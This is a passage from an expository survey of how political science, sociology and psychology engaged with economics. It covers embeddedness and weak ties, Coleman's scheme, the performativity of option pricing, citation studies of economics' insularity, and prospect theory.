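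The National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, responded to the gap between models and tests by holding a workshop in 2001 on the "empirical implications of theoretical models" and supporting summer schools on the subject from 2002. The organizers thought that theorists and statistical researchers had split into separate groups with different training, which left models untested and produced tests that had little to do with any model. They taught graduate students both to build models and to test them. This was close to what Green and Shapiro had asked for, although it kept formal models at the centre.

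Meanwhile, many researchers turned to causal inference, using experiments and chance events to find out what causes what. Some of this work tested rational-choice predictions directly, such as the comparison of narrow winners and losers in congressional elections. But a researcher can measure the effect of a postcard on turnout without any theory of why people vote, and under the new standards a convincing comparison counted for more than an elaborate model. Hindmoor (2010), in *‘Major Combat Operations Have Ended’?*, concluded that attitudes to rational choice had split the discipline in the 1990s, but that changes in how its supporters practised and defended it had since created more common ground.

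In the 2020s formal theorists have taken on a new role, helping other researchers interpret their experiments. In *Theory and Credibility* (2021), Scott Ashworth, Christopher Berry and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argued that a good research design can isolate an effect, but that researchers often need a model to interpret it. Bueno de Mesquita and Scott Tyson had given an example in 2020. Researchers sometimes use rain to estimate how protests influence politics, because rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to the protest's cause. But if a government knows that it rained, it will not take a small crowd as a sign that few people care. An estimate based on rain can therefore miss one of the main ways protests influence politics, which is by showing the government how many people are angry.

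Tara Slough used a similar argument in 2023 to question some experiments on what happens after people make a choice. If a leaflet persuades more residents to complain to the council, a researcher may want to know whether it also makes officials handle complaints better. But some residents complain only because they got the leaflet, so without it officials would have had no complaint from them to handle. Random assignment does not solve this problem, but a simple model of who acts first and what the next person can then do makes it easy to see.

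## How sociologists responded

While economists were writing about families, crime and race, most sociologists left the study of markets to them. Mark Granovetter, an American sociologist, argued in 1985 that this was a mistake, because economists had misunderstood markets too. James Coleman, a sociologist at Chicago, wanted his colleagues to use rational choice theory to explain how societies work. From the late 1990s, other sociologists began to study economists themselves and how economic models change the markets they describe.

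### Markets made of relationships

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that people in societies without modern markets produced and exchanged goods as part of their obligations to kin, rulers and gods. He thought modern markets had separated the economy from those obligations. Scholars who accepted this history could leave the modern economy to economists and study other societies themselves. In *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), Granovetter rejected this division. He suspected that social ties had governed economic life in earlier societies less than Polanyi's followers claimed, and he was sure that they governed modern business far more than economists allowed. He called the dependence of economic action on continuing social relations "embeddedness".

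Granovetter criticized two pictures of human action. In the "undersocialized" picture, which he found in most economics, buyers and sellers are strangers who calculate their own advantage and go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. In the "oversocialized" picture, people have absorbed the norms of their class or culture so completely that they follow them automatically. The economist James Duesenberry had this second picture in mind when he joked, in a comment on Becker's 1960 paper on fertility, that economists study how people make choices, while "sociology is all about how they don't have any choices to make."

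Someone who has absorbed the norms of her class decides as much alone as the rational calculator does. Her friends and colleagues have no further influence on her. Granovetter thought that even economists who wrote about relationships, such as Becker, made the mistake of ignoring how people's particular relationships affect them. Becker's husbands and wives behave as husbands and wives in general would, regardless of their history together.

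Granovetter tested his idea by asking why people in business do not cheat each other more often. Some economists answered that contracts and penalties make cheating too expensive, but people restrained only by penalties will keep looking for ways around them. Others, including Arrow, appealed to a general morality. That may explain why a traveller leaves a tip in a restaurant she will never visit again, but not why a firm trusts one supplier and watches another closely. Granovetter answered that people rely on their own past dealings with someone, or on the word of a friend who has dealt with him. In a burning theatre, each person has reason to run for the door because the strangers around him may run first, but family members in a burning house seldom trample each other because they know they can rely on one another.

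Mark Granovetter did not think that relationships always make people honest. An embezzler needs an employer who trusts him with the accounts, and firms that rig bids need to trust each other. Diamond traders can seal a deal with a handshake because they all know one another, but insiders have also committed some spectacular thefts in their trade.

### Why firms exist

The economist Oliver Williamson had asked why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Suppose a bottle maker spends $1 million on a machine that makes bottles for one brewery, which agrees to a price that will earn him $1.2 million over the machine's life. Once he has bought it, the brewery can demand a lower price. The machine is worth only $200,000 to anyone else, so he will accept any deal that earns him more than that. If he foresees this, he will not buy the machine. A contract could protect him, but no contract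 can cover everything that might happen. Williamson concluded that when a transaction is uncertain, frequent and dependent on such specialized investments, it will usually take place inside one firm, where a manager can settle disputes by giving an order.

Granovetter replied that Williamson had exaggerated both the disorder between firms and the order within them. In Stewart Macaulay's study of Wisconsin businessmen, some salesmen and purchasing agents had dealt with each other for up to 25 years and settled problems by telephone. Robert Eccles found that builders in Massachusetts rarely used more than two or three subcontractors in any trade, although many others were available. Inside firms, orders often had little effect. Melville Dalton described a chemical plant where head office sent people to make surprise counts of spare parts. Department heads usually got a warning and cooperated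 to hide parts in basements and in departments the counters had already visited.

This predicts instead that firms should face more pressure to merge where good working relationships are missing or have gone bad. If the brewer and the bottle maker have worked together well for twenty years, neither needs to buy the other, however specialized the machine. Granovetter also doubted that the most efficient arrangement always prevails, since Williamson had not shown what would eliminate less efficient ones.

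Later research gave Williamson's theory considerable support. The economist Paul Joskow found in 1987, for example, that American power stations signed longer contracts with coal mines when the two had invested more in dealing with each other. Such results are compatible with Granovetter's argument, because specialized investments may make a merger or a long contract more likely while a good relationship makes it less so. Joskow could measure investments from public records, but nobody had comparable records of trust between firms.

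### Dressmakers in New York

The sociologist Brian Uzzi found some evidence for Granovetter's argument that relationships affect economic behavior in the New York garment industry. His mother had been a dressmaker in the city, and people his parents knew helped him start the research, according to the Kellogg School of Management, where he taught. The industry was a hard test of the argument because it had many small firms that could easily replace one another, so relationships should have mattered least there.

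Uzzi (1996) began the research for *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* with 117 hours of interviews at 23 firms. Managers distinguished ordinary dealings from "close" or "special" ones, in which firms trusted each other, shared detailed information and solved problems together. One contractor cut a struggling manufacturer's garments for 40 cents each, half the normal price, because a mutual friend had asked him to help her.

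Another case bears on whether this trust is only self-interest. Game theorists can explain why selfish firms cooperate when each expects future business from the other, but this cooperation should stop once the firms know the relationship is ending. A manufacturer moving production to Asia warned his close contractors nine months ahead, although they could have responded by doing worse work. He did not tell his other contractors. One of the close contractors said he had kept up his quality in return.

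Uzzi then used union records to see which contractors survived 1991, when about a quarter of them closed. To measure how concentrated each contractor's work was, he added up the squares of the shares that went to each manufacturer, as American antitrust agencies do with market shares. A contractor whose work is split 50, 40 and 10 per cent among three manufacturers scores 0.42, while one that divides its work equally among ten scores 0.10. Among 479 contractors, after allowing for age, size and location, the predicted chance of failure was 27 per cent for those with the most scattered work and 14 per cent for those with the most concentrated.

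The harm from too many close ties appeared in the manufacturers' networks. Contractors failed more often if their manufacturers dealt with only a few contractors, and also if the manufacturers spread their work very thinly. They did best when the manufacturers had a mixture of close and distant ties. Uzzi (1997) explains that firms in a closed circle may miss outside news and are vulnerable to outside shocks. Contractors with the best combination of ties had a predicted failure rate of about 7 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for those with the worst.

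The records cannot show that close ties kept contractors in business. They cover 1990 and 1991 together and don't date individual orders. A contractor that lost its main customer and took small jobs from anyone before it closed would therefore look like one that had never had a close tie. Sound firms may also find it easier to keep large customers. The interviews make Uzzi's explanation more plausible. The evidence that partners' close ties did harm is weaker than the rest, and in the fullest version of the analysis it passes only the more lenient of two common statistical tests.

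Uzzi's later work on banking supported the same conclusion. *Embeddedness in the Making of Financial Capital* found that small businesses with social ties to their lender paid lower interest rates.

### The strength of weak ties

Granovetter's most famous idea is that distant ties are valuable. In 1973 he argued that people often learn of jobs from acquaintances, because close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news. Among the professional workers he interviewed near Boston, most of those who had found a job through a contact saw that person only occasionally or rarely.

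These interviews could not show what would have happened to the same people with different contacts. MIT Sloan notes that nobody ran a large experiment on weak ties and employment in the following half-century. In 2022 Karthik Rajkumar and four colleagues, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, published one in *Science*. LinkedIn, a professional networking website, had randomly assigned more than 20 million users to different versions of the program that suggests new contacts. Some versions led people to add more weak ties and others more strong ones. The researchers used only the differences in people's networks that the program had caused, so the results could not be due to ambitious people both making more acquaintances and changing jobs more often.

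Moderately weak ties helped people change jobs the most. In a commentary on the study, Wang and Uzzi (2022) report that a new contact with ten mutual friends was nearly twice as likely to lead to a job change as one with a single mutual friend, but that contacts with 25 or more were less likely to do so than either. When the researchers measured closeness by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties were the most useful. Without the random assignment, strong ties had appeared best in the same data, probably in part because people with many mutual friends work in the same field and would move between the same employers anyway.

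The experiment supports Granovetter's main claim but revises it, since a contact can be too distant to help. But it measured success indirectly. The researchers counted a job change when someone joined a company where a person they had been connected to for at least a year already worked, whether or not that person had done anything to help. They also had no information on race or sex. Wang and Uzzi cite another study in which women seeking their first jobs after graduate school needed close ties to other women as well as weak ties.

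### From society to individuals and back

Coleman ran a seminar on rational choice with Becker at Chicago, founded the journal *Rationality and Society* in 1989 and set out his theory in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). He accepted that sociologists want to explain societies rather than individuals. But he thought that when they linked one fact about a society directly to another, such as Protestantism to the rise of capitalism, they left out the people whose actions connect the two.

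His scheme has three steps. A social condition changes what individuals want, believe or can do. They then choose, and their choices combine to produce a new social condition. A bank run is an example. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1,000 in a sound bank, which keeps $30,000 in cash and has lent the rest.

1. A rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble, and depositors begin to expect others to withdraw their money.
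2. Anyone who expects more than 30 others to withdraw does best to get there first, so everyone goes to the bank.
3. The bank pays the first 30 people, runs out of cash and closes.

Nobody wanted the bank to fail, and depositors with exactly the same preferences would have stayed at home if they had expected each other to do so. The third step is therefore more than addition, and Coleman thought social scientists neglected it more often than the others. The scheme also helps to show where to intervene. If the government insures deposits, the rumour may still spread, but depositors no longer have a reason to run.

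The first step requires sociological work to find out who hears the rumour and whom they believe. Granovetter noted that his approach resembled work by Peter Marsden, who had added social ties to Coleman's models. Coleman and Granovetter disagreed mainly about where to begin. Coleman started with individuals and their interests and asked how relationships arise from them, whereas Granovetter started with the relationships.

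Michael Hechter used rational choice to explain why some groups hold together. In *Principles of Group Solidarity* (1987) he argued that members give more to a group when they cannot easily get its benefits elsewhere and when other members can see who is shirking. Olson had shown that large groups need rewards or penalties, and Hechter added that somebody must be able to tell who deserves them. In 1991 he and Edgar Kiser urged historical sociologists to use general theories of this kind. Kiser used this approach to explain why many early modern rulers sold the right to collect taxes. A ruler who could not watch distant officials might do better to take a fixed sum from a private collector, who then had a strong incentive to collect the tax.

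Margaret Somers made the best-known reply in 1998. She objected that Kiser and Hechter had decided in advance what kind of cause they would find, and would keep their general theory whatever the archives contained. In her view, people's interests come from their relationships and institutions, which have histories, so a careful account of how events unfolded can itself be an explanation. Julia Adams gave the example of the Dutch Republic, where leading families cared about their lineage and honour as well as revenue. Kiser could add family honour to his model, but he would first have to learn about it from historians. His account of tax collection remains useful because historians can check its claim that rulers stopped selling the right to collect taxes as officials became easier to supervise.

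Rational choice sociology stayed small. Its partial successor, analytical sociology, took shape around Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg's collection *Social Mechanisms* (1998). Analytical sociologists kept Coleman's three steps but dropped the requirement that people choose the best option. They explain actions by people's desires, beliefs and opportunities, and often use computer simulations for the third step.

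In an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006), thousands of people could download unfamiliar songs from a website. They were assigned at random to separate groups, and members of some groups could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups because early downloads attracted later ones, although the best songs seldom did very badly. Stigler and Becker had told economists to look to prices and incomes when behaviour differs, but prices could not explain this difference because all the songs were free. Nor could tastes, because random assignment made average tastes the same in every group.

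### Traders who used the formula

Michel Callon, a French sociologist, proposed in 1998 that economists help create the economy they describe. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, examined this claim using the history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. An option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price.

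Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 next month. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth $10 or nothing. An investor can get the same result by borrowing $45 without interest, adding $5 of her own and buying half a share. After repaying the loan, she will have $10 or nothing. The option should therefore cost $5, however likely the share is to rise. If other people will pay $7 for it, she can sell them the option, buy the half share and keep $2 without risk. Such trades, called arbitrage, push the price towards $5.

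Fischer Black and Myron Scholes extended this reasoning, with help from Robert Merton, to a share whose price moves continuously. Their formula, also published in 1973, gives the price of an option to buy as

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the share price, K the price at which the owner may buy, T the time left and r the interest rate. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the area under a bell curve. A trader can look up everything except σ, the share's volatility, which she has to estimate. If the interest rate is zero, a three-month option to buy a $100 share for $100 is worth about $4 when volatility is 20 per cent a year and about $6 when it is 30 per cent.

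At first, market prices often differed substantially from the formula's. The formula assumed that people could trade constantly at no cost and borrow freely, which was far from true in 1973. MacKenzie and Millo give two reasons why the fit then improved. Trading became cheaper and regulators relaxed some rules, which made the assumptions more realistic. Traders also began to use the formula. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the exchange floor to find options that were too cheap or too expensive, and their trades moved market prices towards the calculated ones. Economists had also helped the exchange to open by persuading regulators that options were more than gambling.

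MacKenzie and Millo conclude that the theory succeeded "not because it discovered preexisting price patterns" but because the market changed. An economist could answer that the theory had correctly predicted all along what would happen once arbitrage became cheap. Both accounts fit the theory's improved accuracy, since trading became cheaper at the same time as use of the formula spread.

After the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, options that protect their owners against a crash became more expensive than the option-pricing formula implies, and they have generally stayed so. Traders still used the formula every day, so using a model is not enough to make it true. MacKenzie (2006) adds that the theory behind the formula may have made the crash worse. Many pension funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from the theory that required them to sell as prices fell. One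 fund can do this without affecting the market, but when many did it at once, their sales pushed prices down further and violated the formula's assumption that prices move smoothly. MacKenzie uses the term "counterperformativity" for cases in which using a model makes the economy less like the model.

The sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) worried that the idea set the bar too low to be interesting, because people make markets and so, in a weak sense, "perform" every economic theory that anyone uses. MacKenzie rejected the opposite extreme, that any formula would have worked if the right people had proposed it. The example of the $5 option supports him, because traders who followed a formula that gave $7 would have lost money to anyone who calculated the price correctly.

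A model's good fit is weaker evidence for it after people have begun to act on the model. Researchers can look at prices from before people began using it, compare markets where people use it with markets where they don't, or test its assumptions directly. The self-fulfilling beliefs in the theory of statistical discrimination raise the same problem.

### What economists took up

Embeddedness has produced the largest body of lasting research of the three. Sociologists still study how ties between firms, lenders and workers affect prices and whether firms survive, and large experiments have tested part of the theory. Granovetter (2005) restated the theory for economists in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

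Economists took up networks more readily than the word "embeddedness". James Montgomery modelled hiring through workers' contacts in 1991. In 2013 Abhijit Banerjee and three other economists found that small loans spread further in Indian villages when the lender first told people with well-placed contacts. But economists have usually explained trust as a calculation about future business, which leaves out what Granovetter and Uzzi thought distinctive. Williamson conceded in 1994 that his theory concentrated on pairs of firms and gave networks "short shrift".

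Coleman's influence is harder to trace because his approach was already close to economics. Many economists adopted "social capital", a term he did much to popularize, for people's useful relationships. In *Social Economics* (2001), Becker and Kevin Murphy included other people's behaviour in the utility function. Within sociology, Coleman's three steps have outlasted his insistence on rational choice.

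MacKenzie's work founded a lively sociology of finance but had less effect on economists. Paul Samuelson praised MacKenzie's book as an exciting story well told, but Healy (2009) points out that Samuelson didn't mention its theoretical argument. Economists have nevertheless found the same problem in their own data. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff reported in 2016 that the extra profit from a method of predicting share returns falls sharply after academics publish it, partly because investors read the research and trade on it.

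## How insular and how dominant economics is

Economists who adopted sociologists' research on networks seldom adopted the theory behind it. Researchers count references to find out whether economists generally treat other disciplines this way. They call a discipline insular if most of its references are to its own publications. For example, if articles in an economics journal contain 1,000 references and 800 are to economics publications, the share within the field is 80 per cent.

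The share of economics references that cite other economics, a common measure of insularity, depends heavily on which journals represent the discipline. Suppose economics had only two journals, a general one with 800 of its 1,000 references to economics and a transport one with 400 of its 1,000. The share is 80 per cent for the general journal but 60 per cent for the two together. If the transport journal grows to 3,000 references in the same proportions, the combined share falls to 50 per cent, although neither journal has become more open. Researchers also have to decide whether finance counts as economics, whether to include books, and whether a reference in a leading journal should count for more than one in an obscure journal.

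### References in the leading journals

*The Superiority of Economists* (2015), an article by two sociologists and an economist, Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, gives the best-known figures. In 1997, 81 per cent of references in economics were to work in the same field, compared with 59 per cent in political science, 53 per cent in anthropology and 52 per cent in sociology. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs had taken these figures from National Science Foundation data on a sample of the most-cited journals in each field.

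Fourcade and colleagues also compared the flagship journals of three American professional associations between 2000 and 2009.

| Citing journal | To top economics journals | To top political science journals | To top sociology journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 40.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 4.1% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
| *American Sociological Review* | 2.3% | 2.0% | 22% |

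The 40.3 per cent is not comparable with the 81 per cent, because the table counts only references to the top 25 journals in each field but divides by all references, so a reference to a book or a minor economics journal lowers the figure. The table still shows that political scientists cited economists about five times as often as economists cited them, and that for sociologists the ratio was nearly eight. Pierre Bourdieu, the most-cited name in American sociology, was mentioned once in the *American Economic Review* in those ten years, and Granovetter four times. Becker was mentioned 41 times in the *American Sociological Review*, though Fourcade and colleagues suspect that sociologists often cite economists to criticize them.

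They trace part of the imbalance to economists' rule of treating tastes as fixed. An economist who follows it has little use for research on how society shapes what people want, which is much of what sociologists do. Many economists also dismiss evidence from interviews and fieldwork as anecdotal.

A 2006 survey of American professors suggests that many economists are content with this. About 57 per cent of economists disagreed that, in general, "interdisciplinary knowledge is better than knowledge obtained by a single discipline", compared with 28 per cent of political scientists, 25 per cent of sociologists and 9 per cent of psychologists. The survey went to only 100 people in each field, and 44 per cent of the economists replied, so their figure could easily be 15 percentage points out even if those who replied were typical. The difference between economists and sociologists is probably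 too large to be due to chance. However, someone who thinks that neither kind of knowledge is better in general would also have disagreed, so the answers do not necessarily show contempt for other fields.

### How often other disciplines cite economics

Angrist, Azoulay and three other economists replied in the working paper *Inside Job or Deep Impact?* (2017; revised version 2020). They agreed that economics had historically been the least outward-looking social science, but denied that it was still uniquely insular.

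For each discipline, they started with one or two flagship journals and listed the 50 journals that articles in them had cited most in any decade since 1970. They then weighted the listed journals by how often they were cited. A journal cited ten times as often as another in the *American Economic Review* gets ten times the weight, so the results mostly describe prominent journals.

On this measure, economists still cite other social sciences less than sociologists and political scientists do, but since about 1990 they have cited them more than psychologists have. Recently, only about 2.5 per cent of economists' references went to political science, and a little over 1 per cent each to psychology and sociology.

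Other disciplines' citations of economics have grown faster than its citations of them. Angrist and colleagues examined sixteen other disciplines and found that economics was the most-cited social science in seven and roughly tied for first in two more. Its share of references in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, had doubled since the late 1990s to about 13 per cent. In public health, its share had risen from almost nothing to 2 per cent. In finance, it had fallen from over 40 per cent in the 1970s to just under 30 per cent.

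Much of the growth came from empirical work. The researchers trained an algorithm to sort about 137,000 economics articles into empirical, theoretical and statistical-methods papers. By 2015, nearly 70 per cent of the references to economics in the other social sciences were to empirical papers. The empirical share of references within economics also rose, from just under 30 per cent in 1990 to 50 per cent in 2015.

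This complicates the idea that other disciplines adopt Becker's method when they draw on economics. A sociologist who cites an economist today is more likely to want an estimate of what a policy did than a model of maximizing behaviour. Computer scientists are an exception, because they mostly cite game theory and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested people produce a desired result.

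The study leaves out history and the humanities, where scholars rely more on books, and it counts hostile citations along with favorable ones. A rise in citations of economics also does not show that economists have learned more from other disciplines.

### A closed core and an open periphery

Truc, Santerre and colleagues (2023), in *The interdisciplinarity of economics*, studied thousands of journals going back to the 1950s and, for their main results, counted every reference equally. They found that economics had been uniquely insular but opened quickly after the 1990s, especially to management and environmental science. Economics and management were still the least outward-looking of the social sciences and humanities. The most influential journals in other major social sciences had helped to open up their disciplines, but those in economics had contributed little.

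This seems to conflict with the finding that psychologists cite other fields less than economists do. The results probably differ because Angrist and colleagues count only references to other social sciences, while the other study counts references to every other discipline. A psychologist's citation of a neurologist therefore counts only in the other study.

Fourcade and colleagues found that between 19 and 25 per cent of references in five leading economics journals had consistently gone to work outside economics since the Second World War, but the mix of fields changed. References to mathematics peaked in the mid-1970s and then almost vanished, while references to finance grew steadily and those to political science recovered a little. Economists in these journals could therefore cite more political science without citing more outside work overall.

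*Self-Referentiality and Asymmetric Knowledge Flows Between Journals. The Case of Economics* (Baccini and Debernardi, 2026) is the most detailed study. It covers 707 journals from EconLit, the American Economic Association's index of economic research, grouped into 34 clusters by subject, references, authors and editors. Across all the journals, the share of references within economics fell from 59.6 per cent in 2006–2008 to 58.5 per cent in 2012–2014 and 54.2 per cent in 2019–2021.

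One cluster, which Baccini and Debernardi call the core, moved the other way. Its 33 journals include the five most prestigious general ones, all those of the American Economic Association, and the leading journals in macroeconomics, labour and development. More than 80 per cent of the core's references were to economics throughout the period, and the share rose. In the typical cluster, the share was half or less.

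The choice of journals, not a 20-point rise in economists' openness, largely explains the gap between the 81 per cent reported for 1997 and the 60 per cent reported for a decade later. The earlier figure came from the most-cited journals, where the share is still above 80 per cent. The later figure averages those journals with hundreds of others on subjects such as accounting, transport and health, where citations to other fields are common.

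The choice of journals affects the share more than the passage of time does. When Baccini and Debernardi used Truc and colleagues' shorter list, the share for 2019–2021 was 50.2 per cent, but with the classification in OpenAlex, a free database of research, it was 71 per cent. The gap of about 21 points is several times the fall they found between 2006–2008 and 2019–2021. The share fell on all three lists, so the direction of change is more certain than the level. Some of the fall may come from the growth of applied subjects, as with the transport journal in the example, rather than from economists in established subjects reading more widely.

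### Who depends on whom

Baccini and Debernardi also measured whether economists in one cluster rely on another cluster more than the reverse. Their asymmetry index for clusters i and j is

RA = Rᵢⱼ/Rᵢ − Rⱼᵢ/Rⱼ,

where Rᵢⱼ is the number of references from i to j, and Rᵢ is the total number of references in i. Suppose articles in the core contain 10,000 references, of which 200 are to labour journals, and articles in labour journals contain 2,000, of which 800 are to the core. The core's index is 2 per cent minus 40 per cent, or −0.38. A negative number means that authors in the core rely less on labour journals than labour economists rely on the core. If each relied equally on the other, the index would be zero.

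The core's index was negative with every other cluster. Only labour economics had a roughly balanced exchange with the core in 2006–2008, and by 2019–2021 it too depended heavily on the core. Finance journals drew on the core more than they supplied it, but were net suppliers to most other clusters.

The index adjusts for how many references each cluster makes, but not for how much each publishes. Suppose one field publishes 900 articles and another 100, and all their authors choose references at random from the 1,000. The larger field will make 10 per cent of its references to the smaller one and receive 90 per cent of the smaller one's references. The larger field's index will be −0.8, although no author preferred either field. Size is unlikely to explain the position of the core, which has only 33 of the 707 journals.

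The number of journals in each field may explain more of the citation imbalance between disciplines. Truc and colleagues counted 384 journals in economics and 160 in sociology. If the journals were of similar size and authors chose what to cite at random, sociologists would cite economists about 2.4 times as often as economists cited them. The ratio in the flagship journals was nearly eight, even though that comparison used 25 journals from each field. Economists therefore probably do neglect sociology.

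Baccini and Debernardi interpret the closing of the core as a defence of established methods after the 2008 financial crisis, helped by editors shared among many of the core journals. The timing fits, but they do not test motive directly. Authors may also cite the core more because competition for space there has increased and the strongest papers now appear in fewer places.

### Pay, hierarchy and Congress

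Many small specialties are insular without being powerful, but economists also have unusually high status, which shows in their pay. In 2012, American university teachers of economics earned an average of $103,000, compared with $76,000 for sociologists. The best-paid tenth earned at least $160,000 in economics and $118,000 in sociology. These figures exclude consulting, which adds substantially to some economists' income.

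Economics is also more hierarchical than neighbouring disciplines. Between 2010 and 2014, 72 per cent of the elected council members of the American Economic Association came from the top five departments, compared with 20 per cent for the sociologists' association and 12 per cent for the political scientists'. In the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which is edited at Harvard, 57.6 per cent of authors had earned their doctorates at the top five departments, compared with 35.4 per cent in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Shin-Kap Han compared hiring in seven disciplines and found that leading departments hired one another's graduates more in economics than in any of the others, including mathematics.

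Economists also have better access to government. Thomas Maher and three colleagues counted social scientists' appearances at US congressional hearings between 1946 and 2016, and found that economists testified far more often than anthropologists, political scientists, psychologists or sociologists. The count measures access rather than persuasion, since committees often invite witnesses who already agree with them. Congress also spends much of its time on taxes and budgets, where economists are the obvious people to ask.

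### Why economists have this status

Many economists attribute their field's dominance to its tools. Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, wrote in 1999 that sociologists and political scientists had "less powerful analytical tools" and knew less, "or so we believe". The growth of citations from other fields gives this explanation some support, because a public health researcher has little reason to cite economics she can't use. But the tools behind much of that growth, such as randomized trials, did not originate in economics, and anyone can use them. Better tools also don't explain why a few departments hold so much of the authority within economics.

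Fourcade and colleagues put more weight on organization. Economics students learn much the same material everywhere, departments rank their own graduates for employers, and a few journals largely decide whose work matters. A government that consults economists is therefore likely to get fairly consistent advice. It is hard to tell whether economists agree because the leading departments control so much, or accept that control because they already agree. Organization explains the closed core well, but it cannot by itself make a discipline powerful. When Michèle Lamont studied panels that award research grants, she found that historians judged work in their own field about as consistently as economists did, yet historians have far less influence in government or business.

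Demand from business and government explains economists' pay better. A 2004 survey found 549 people with economics doctorates teaching at the 20 leading American business schools, nearly as many as the 637 in the 20 leading economics departments. An economics department that wants to keep its staff has to compete with those schools' salaries, whereas few firms try to hire sociologists. Freeman thought that, among academics in the arts and sciences, only computer scientists and engineers had better prospects than economists, and employers outside universities also want computer scientists and engineers.

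An explanation based on demand for economists also fits what happened after 2008. Few economists had foreseen the financial crisis, yet according to Fourcade and colleagues it increased demand for their expertise. Officials in a crisis need estimates of what a bank rescue or a tax cut will do, and economists still provided those estimates. This demand is hard to separate from economists' tools, since governments want economists partly because their methods produce a number and a recommendation.

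Fourcade and colleagues worry that such demand affects what economists conclude, and see the growing citation of finance as one sign of its influence. Angrist and colleagues found that sociologists cite business research almost as much as economists do, which makes citations weak evidence of that influence. Luigi Zingales examined the conclusions of 150 of the most-downloaded papers on executive pay. Those with no author at a business school were less likely to defend the level of executives' pay and more likely to criticize it. Business schools may have influenced their staff, or economists who already approved of high executive pay may have been more willing to work there.

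## What economics took from psychology

Economists cite few psychologists, but around 1980 some began to adopt a theory of choice that two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, had written with economists in mind. Their paper, "Prospect Theory", appeared in 1979 in *Econometrica*, one of the most mathematical of the leading economics journals. Critics had complained for decades that real people are not calculating machines, whereas the paper gave examples in which most people broke an axiom of the economists' own account of risky choice, expected utility theory. It also offered a formula to replace expected utility theory. Prospect theory became central to behavioral economics, which uses psychological findings about how people depart from the standard model of choice.

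### Breaking an axiom

Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent took the certain sum. They also asked the same people to choose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and 65 per cent chose the chance of the larger prize.

Each choice looks sensible, but an expected-utility maximizer cannot make both. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice means that U(3,000) is greater than 0.8U(4,000). The second means that 0.2U(4,000) is greater than 0.25U(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8U(4,000) greater than U(3,000), which contradicts the first result. The contradiction holds however much people value each sum of money, so economists could not dismiss it as a matter of taste.

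The French economist Maurice Allais had published a similar example in 1953. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reports an experiment in which 156 money managers chose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, and 53 per cent made a pair of choices that violated the same axiom.

### Weighing gains and losses

Prospect theory changes expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present position, instead of their total wealth. They also give outcomes decision weights that differ from the probabilities. In the 1992 version, the value of a change x is

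v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent of 0.88 means that a second $100 matters slightly less than the first. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the greater weight people put on losses than on equal gains. Both numbers are median estimates from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford.

An even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 gains $5 on average, but a loss-averse person refuses it. Ignoring the exponent and the decision weights, its value to her is half of 110 minus half of 2.25 × 100, or 55 − 112.5 = −57.5. With the exponent, the gain is worth about 63 and the loss about −129, so she still refuses. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students how large the gain would have to be to make the bet acceptable, the median answer was $202. Their fitted formula implies more than $250, so it describes even these students only roughly.

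Decision weights matter most for unlikely and nearly certain events. The experimenters worked out which guaranteed sum each student valued as much as a gamble.

| Gamble | Average result | Median equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The first and third rows help explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In the last row, people facing a probable loss take a bad gamble to avoid a certain loss. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the whole pattern.

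### Rabin's argument

Economists already had an explanation for refusing the $110 gamble. The richer a person is, the less an extra dollar is worth to her, so the $110 she might win may be worth less to her than the $100 she might lose. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation has absurd consequences.

If a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth, then each of the 110 dollars above her present wealth must be worth, on average, at most ten elevenths as much to her as each of the 100 dollars below it. Because every further dollar is worth less than the last, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most ten elevenths as much as a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of each further $210. After 100 such steps she is $21,000 richer, and an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth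 at the start. Rabin calculated that she would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

Loss aversion has no such consequence, because the reference point moves as she gets richer. If she simply gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, she will take an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning anything over $2,250.

Some economists replied that expected utility theory does not specify whether outcomes are levels of wealth or changes in income, and that the argument fails if they are changes. They are right, but treating outcomes as changes means accepting prospect theory's main departure from economists' usual practice. The argument also assumes that a person would refuse the gamble over a wide range of wealth. Its most extreme conclusions do not apply to someone who would refuse only while poor.

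### Building a field

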